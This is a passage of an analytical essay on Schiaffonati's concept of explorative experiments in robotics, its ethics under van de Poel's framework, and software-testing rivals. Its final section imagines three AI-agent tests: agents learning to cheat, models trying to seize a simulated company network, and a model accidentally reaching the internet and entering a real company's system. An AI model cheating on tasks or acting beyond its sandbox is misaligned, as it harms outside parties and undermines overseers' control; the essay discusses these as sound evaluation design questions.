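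She proposes a large red button to stop the robot when a victim is in danger. A trapped person may be unable to reach it, and an operator may have lost radio contact. Stopping the robot could also do harm if it is carrying someone out of a room full of gas. The button stops only one machine, whereas van de Poel's condition requires people to be willing to end the whole experiment. A rescue service would then have to decide, after some bad results, to take its robots out of use, and somebody would need the authority to make that decision.

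The conditions on autonomy are much harder to meet. Schiaffonati accepts that victims cannot give informed consent in an emergency and offers several partial substitutes. The robot could have lights and sounds so that victims notice it. A legitimate public body could approve its use, and former victims could help design the experiments. Conscious victims should be able to refuse to be carried by a robot.

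Some of these proposals are much more useful than others. A victim can learn from lights and sounds that a robot has arrived, but not what it might do wrong. The right to refuse means little unless a human rescuer is close enough to take over, and an unconscious victim cannot use it. Former victims could contribute more, because they know what it is like to be trapped and can give their views before anything has gone wrong, although they cannot consent for the next victim. In some places experimenters could also ask the likely victims. Workers at a chemical plant, for example, could discuss and vote on rescue robots long before a leak.

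Victims are also extremely vulnerable experimental subjects, and Schiaffonati recognises the difficulty that the robots are meant for them. Van de Poel's condition allows experiments on vulnerable people who particularly benefit from the technology. But early in a series of trials nobody knows whether the robots help victims, so the justification for experimenting on them has to rest mainly on extra protection, such as a human team working alongside the robots.

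The definition of explorative experiments raises a further problem. In 2018 Amigoni and Schiaffonati explicitly left aside cases where non-technical people take part in the evaluation. Yet the ethical framework they adopted in the same article gives experimental subjects a say in how an experiment is set up, monitored and stopped. They could reconcile the two by treating the explorative experiment as the engineers' part of a larger social experiment, but then the method would supply only part of the ethics. Schiaffonati later proposed bringing in former victims, which would instead widen the method to include people who are not engineers.

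Even good conditions protect people only when someone applies them. Mollen (2024) points out that the rules for research often depend on which institution runs it and who funds it, so participants and bystanders receive unequal protection. The same robot could knock someone over in a regulated or an unregulated trial, and Mollen finds no difference between the two kinds of research that would justify the unequal protection.

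### Does calling it an experiment help?

In 2013, the philosopher Martin Peterson objected to the idea behind the framework, that new technologies are social experiments. Van de Poel replied that year in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments*. He describes Peterson as objecting to replacing the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with the question of whether it is an acceptable social experiment. Peterson thought the new question brings in matters irrelevant to the old one, and used President Truman and the atomic bomb as an example. Van de Poel answered that some considerations, such as whether there were other ways to stop the war, are clearly relevant even though they have nothing to do with the old question.

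Rescue robots offer some support for van de Poel. The same robot may be acceptable in an empty warehouse and unacceptable among injured people, so judging the machine alone is not enough. Peterson could reply that the old question only needs to be more specific: is it acceptable to use this robot here and now? That seems right, and it means that most of the 16 conditions could still hold without the word "experiment". But calling the robot's use an experiment adds a duty to learn from it. A rescue service that used a helpful robot for years without recording its failures would be running a bad experiment, though it might be doing nothing wrong by the usual standards.

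In *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?*, Peterson (2017) criticised three possible motivations for the view. *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, Oxford University Press's summary of a chapter of his textbook, concedes that the new question might be easier to answer but notes that no institution has formally tested this incremental approach. From 1972 to 1995, by contrast, the United States formally assessed technologies before they were introduced.

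### From possibilities to specifications

While the ethical argument was growing, the definition of explorative experiments changed again. In 2015 their purpose was to investigate an artefact's possibilities. In *Explorative Experiments and Digital Humanism*, Schiaffonati says that engineers perform them to check whether artefacts "meet the desired specifications", and she repeats this in 2022. Both texts also keep the older aim of finding an artefact's possibilities and limits, and seem to treat the two aims as the same.

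Checking a specification is a different task, since engineers must already have one and so know what they will measure. Schiaffonati's example is a requirement to locate every victim within a given time, with the number of missed victims as the measure. Testing such a requirement is a trial experiment in Tedre's sense, and it is easiest in a mock disaster, where the organisers know how many victims they have hidden.

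A looser reading is possible, because Schiaffonati also writes that engineers evaluate "whether and how" an artefact fulfils its function. A function such as finding victims is much less specific than a list of requirements. Engineers might discover that their robot finds everyone on time but frightens people into hiding. They would have learned through exploration that the specification was incomplete, and could add a requirement to check in the next trial.

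The ethical argument depends on this looser reading. Under incrementalism, people should watch for effects they did not foresee, and the specification cannot include those effects. An engineer who checked only the specified search time would record the frightening robot as a success.

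## Objections, rival accounts and AI tests up to 2026

Few people outside Schiaffonati's circle seem to have written about explorative experiments, and there is no well-known critique of them. The objections below therefore come from wider debates about testing or from tensions within her work.

In an outside review, *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026) sorted 247 papers on robot testing into the categories that software engineers use. They put Amigoni and Schiaffonati's paper under "exploratory testing", in which developers invent and adapt tests as they go, looking for "hidden properties" that could make a system fail. It is the only paper they list under any technique that relies mainly on developers' experience. They also call the experiments "exploratory", a word Schiaffonati had deliberately avoided.

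### A new name for old practices?

If software testers already have a category for this work, "explorative experiment" may be an unnecessary one. Schiaffonati has never claimed much originality for the idea, describing it as "not new" in 2015 and listing several related approaches in 2022. These include design experiments in political science, where researchers try to refine a real-world intervention and have trouble isolating the effect of any single variable, and design science research in information systems, where people learn by building and evaluating artefacts.

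| Existing category | What it shares with explorative experiments | What Schiaffonati adds |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory experimentation in natural science | Researchers look for regularities without a theory to direct them | The object is an artefact, which can work well or badly |
| Field and design experiments | Researchers cannot isolate single variables | A judgement of how well an artefact conforms to its design |
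| Design science research | Researchers improve an artefact in rounds | An account of experimental control |
| Exploratory testing of software | Testers choose the next test in the light of the last one | A reason why they cannot plan all the tests beforehand |

None of these categories covers everything in her definition, but that alone does not make explorative experiments a separate kind. The judgement of quality separates them from political science but not from software testing, where every test compares what a program does with what it should do. Chur and colleagues also count 41 papers on field-based testing and say one of its purposes is to uncover unexpected behaviour in real settings, which is very close to switching on the robot in front of a round obstacle.

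Her best reply is that her experimenters have to explore, because nobody can list everything a damaged building may contain and more planning would help only up to a point. A software tester, by contrast, can choose to explore a sorting program even if its specification is complete and planned tests would have done just as well. This difference makes "explorative" a useful description of why a test has to stay open-ended, but it is a weak reason to add a sixth kind of experiment to Tedre's five.

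### Denning's complaint, again

Without the stated hypothesis that Denning demanded, a team can keep adjusting its robot until something works and then report what worked. Amigoni and Schiaffonati admitted that limited repeatability could make results look too good.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has a 30% chance of crossing a corridor on each run, independent of the other runs. If its builders try five times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A paper that described only a successful run would badly mislead readers about the robot's reliability.

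Chur and colleagues find that robot testing is often ad hoc, and warn that this limits its repeatability and can damage the credibility of published results. Their survey also casts some doubt on Schiaffonati's view that the main obstacle is the difficulty of controlling robots and their surroundings. They found no robotics papers on two techniques that engineers can use at a desk, whatever the robot's surroundings are like. One is boundary value analysis, in which testers try values just on either side of a limit, such as 39% and 41% for a robot that should recharge when its battery falls to 40%. The other is statement testing, which checks that every instruction in a program runs at least once.

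This evidence favours Denning, but not decisively, because engineers may use such techniques without writing papers about them. Selecting the papers also involved a good deal of judgement. When pairs of reviewers screened the same 60 titles, they agreed on only half.

A defender of Schiaffonati could answer that exploration need not be improvised. Steinle made this point about physics, and software engineers have since automated some kinds of exploration. In fuzz testing, a program feeds a system many random inputs while testers watch for crashes, without having specified the correct response to each input. In property-based testing, engineers state a rule that must hold on every run, for example that a restaurant robot never exceeds 0.8 metres a second, and a program varies the conditions in search of a violation. Because the rule is a requirement, engineers can recognise a failure without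 predicting the robot's path, so the test can be open-ended and still have a clear plan.

However, automation does not remove the original problem. AmbieGen, one of the tools in the survey, generates simulated environments and favours those in which a robot gets blocked or collides. In Chur and colleagues' restaurant example, it varies the size of the room and the sizes and positions of the obstacles, but not their shape. If every obstacle were a box, AmbieGen would not find the robot's trouble with barrels, however long it ran, unless somebody first thought to make shape a variable.

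Independent testing would also help. In a robot competition, the organisers set the task and keep the score, so a robot's builders have less opportunity to leave out its bad runs. Schiaffonati took part in a European project on such competitions from 2012 to 2015, and in 2018 she and Amigoni published a chapter on competitions as experiments. If she wants to keep the overlap between designers and experimenters in her definition, she could at least ask them to report every run.

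### How far can designers predict?

In 2022 Schiaffonati said it is "almost impossible" to predict what will happen in a new setting without experimenting there. Two papers she co-wrote support a milder view.

In *Toward generalization of experimental results for autonomous robots* (2017), Amigoni, Luperto and Schiaffonati argued that a robot's performance in one test setting reveals little about how it would perform elsewhere. They attributed this largely to test settings that did not represent the places where robots might work, and proposed strategies for making results generalize better. The problem is partly one of sampling, and that part can be remedied.

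Suppose a team picked 20 hospitals at random from all those that might buy its robot, and the robot coped in 18 of them. The team could estimate its success rate across all the hospitals at 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97%, without knowing which features of each building mattered. Severe uncertainty is supposed to rule out such probabilistic predictions. The method works because hospitals exist in large numbers and stay where they are, so the team can sample them at random. It could not do this with future events such as next year's gas leaks.

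Simulation offers another way to predict. Datteri and Schiaffonati (2023), in *Computer simulations and surrogative reasoning for the design of new robots*, examine how engineers use it before a robot exists. Take a client who wants a fast robotic vacuum cleaner:

1. The engineers turn "fast" into a measurable requirement, such as the time the robot may take to map and clean a given area.
2. They propose a design, which describes the robot's working parts and what each of them does.
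3. They write a program that simulates a robot built to this design, together with the room.
4. They run it and compare the simulated cleaning time with the requirement. Then they accept the design or revise it.

Datteri and Schiaffonati call the result a conditional prediction, meaning that the robot would behave in a certain way if it worked as the design describes. They give the example of weather, where predicting that it will rain tomorrow is different from predicting that it would rain tomorrow if a particular model of the atmosphere were true. Engineers use conditional predictions to test the hypothesis that a certain mechanism can produce the behaviour they want.

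Schiaffonati's later work with Datteri fits awkwardly with her 2015 account. In 2015 she doubted whether it was clear what a theory in computer engineering would be. By 2023 she and Datteri were treating a robot's design as a theoretical model that engineers can test and reject before they build anything. They also accept that engineers can simulate unstructured surroundings "to a reasonable degree of accuracy" and predict how existing robots will behave "in many foreseeable circumstances".

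The word "foreseeable" leaves room for exploration. Datteri and Schiaffonati point out that a conditional prediction holds only if the program translates the design correctly, the parts of the program unrelated to the robot do not disturb the result, and the simulated surroundings are accurate. An explorative experimenter cannot rely on that accuracy. For example, a simulated wheel slips only if somebody has given the floor a suitable friction value. Chur and colleagues add that simulators model friction and wear poorly, and that the same simulation can give different results on different computers.

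Simulations can also be exploratory. Schiaffonati opened her 2015 paper by observing that they often play this role in fields without a secure theory, and Durán examines the role in *The Non-theory-driven Character of Computer Simulations and Their Role as Exploratory Strategies* (2023). So "almost impossible" is too strong. Designers can predict a fair amount about conditions they have thought of, and they can add to those conditions after each failure. Her claim still holds for the conditions they have not thought of, which in a collapsed building may be the ones that matter most.

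### Studying machines as if they were animals

In their 2019 article *Machine Behaviour*, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed a different response to unpredictable machines. As Schiaffonati describes it, they wanted researchers to study machines in their environments with the methods of the behavioural sciences, by analogy with animals. She suggested instead that engineering needs its own experimental method.

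The difference follows from her view of artefacts, since engineers must also judge whether a rescue robot is any good at finding people.

But that concerns what researchers do with a result more than how they obtain it. Behavioural scientists have long worked with subjects whose individual behaviour they cannot predict. They assign subjects to groups at random, treat the groups differently, and compare the averages. Doctors can test a painkiller in the same way without knowing how any particular patient will respond. Unpredictability is therefore a weak argument for a separate method. Engineers could use the same designs and add their own judgement of whether the machine served its purpose, but these designs would not guarantee that the experiment includes the conditions the machine will meet outside it.

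Schiaffonati's more recent work concerns trust in AI. In 2023 she and three colleagues published *Keep trusting!*, a defence of the notion of trustworthy AI. From 2022 she was a local coordinator of an Italian project on bias, risk and opacity that covers the design and verification of AI systems. This work is connected with experiments because verification checks a system against stated requirements, which may omit the behaviour that makes the system untrustworthy, as in the case of the robot that frightens victims into hiding.

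### Three imagined tests of AI agents

The concept of explorative experiments grew out of robotics, but AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, raise similar questions. Three invented tests, none of them Schiaffonati's, give an idea of how well the concept fits these agents.

In the first, researchers test whether agents learn to cheat from one another. They register their hypothesis and plan before collecting any data, then randomly assign thousands of agents to two groups. Agents in one group see a teammate cheat and get away with it, while those in the other see a teammate do the task honestly. The researchers then compare how often the two groups cheat.

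This would be a controlled experiment, and Denning would have little to object to. The researchers could test their hypothesis with a priori control even if nobody could predict what any single agent would do. Such control is easier with software than with robots, because researchers can start thousands of copies of an agent in the same state, while two robots of the same model already differ slightly. Newell and Simon saw no need for a hundred copies of a program because they could look inside it. Looking inside a machine-learned model reveals much less, so the copies matter more.

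Such an experiment would also weaken the contrast between machine behaviour and engineering. It resembles a study of how habits spread among people, but calling a habit "cheating" judges whether an agent did its task properly. The experiment wouldn't refute Schiaffonati, because the researchers chose the agents' surroundings. Amigoni and colleagues' question about whether robots are tested in representative settings also applies here, since cheating might spread at a different rate among agents in a working company.

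The second test is more mixed. Outside testers build a well-protected simulated company network, ask two AI models to take control of it, and count how often each succeeds. This is a comparison experiment with a measure of success that the testers can set beforehand.

The test also has an explorative side if the testers have not planted a way in. In that case they can recognise a successful run but cannot describe one in advance, so in Schiaffonati's terms they are investigating the realm of possibilities. The test departs from her later definition in one respect, because the testers did not build the models.

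If the testers discover afterwards that a setup error gave one model more access at the start than the other, the comparison was unfair. They can remove the extra access and run the test again, which would be a posteriori control in the stricter sense of using one run to control the next.

In both cases the agents stay within environments that people built for them. In the third case, the testers tell a model it is working in a simulation, but a setup mistake has connected it to the internet. The model carries on with its task and enters a real company's system.

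Schiaffonati's definition assumes that somebody places an artefact in its environment and knows when this happens. Here the model enters the outside world by accident, so nobody is ready to exercise a posteriori control, and the company becomes part of a test without being asked. Introducing a technology in small steps does not protect anyone if the people in charge do not know which step they have reached. This is a reason to put van de Poel's condition on containing risks ahead of any plan to learn from what goes wrong.

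Calling this accident an explorative experiment would be a stretch, since the testers did not set out to study real systems. Still, they could learn something from it about the model that a test confined to a simulation might have missed. They could then test a hypothesis drawn from the accident in a controlled experiment on a sealed network, varying how much evidence the model receives that its surroundings are real and measuring when it stops.
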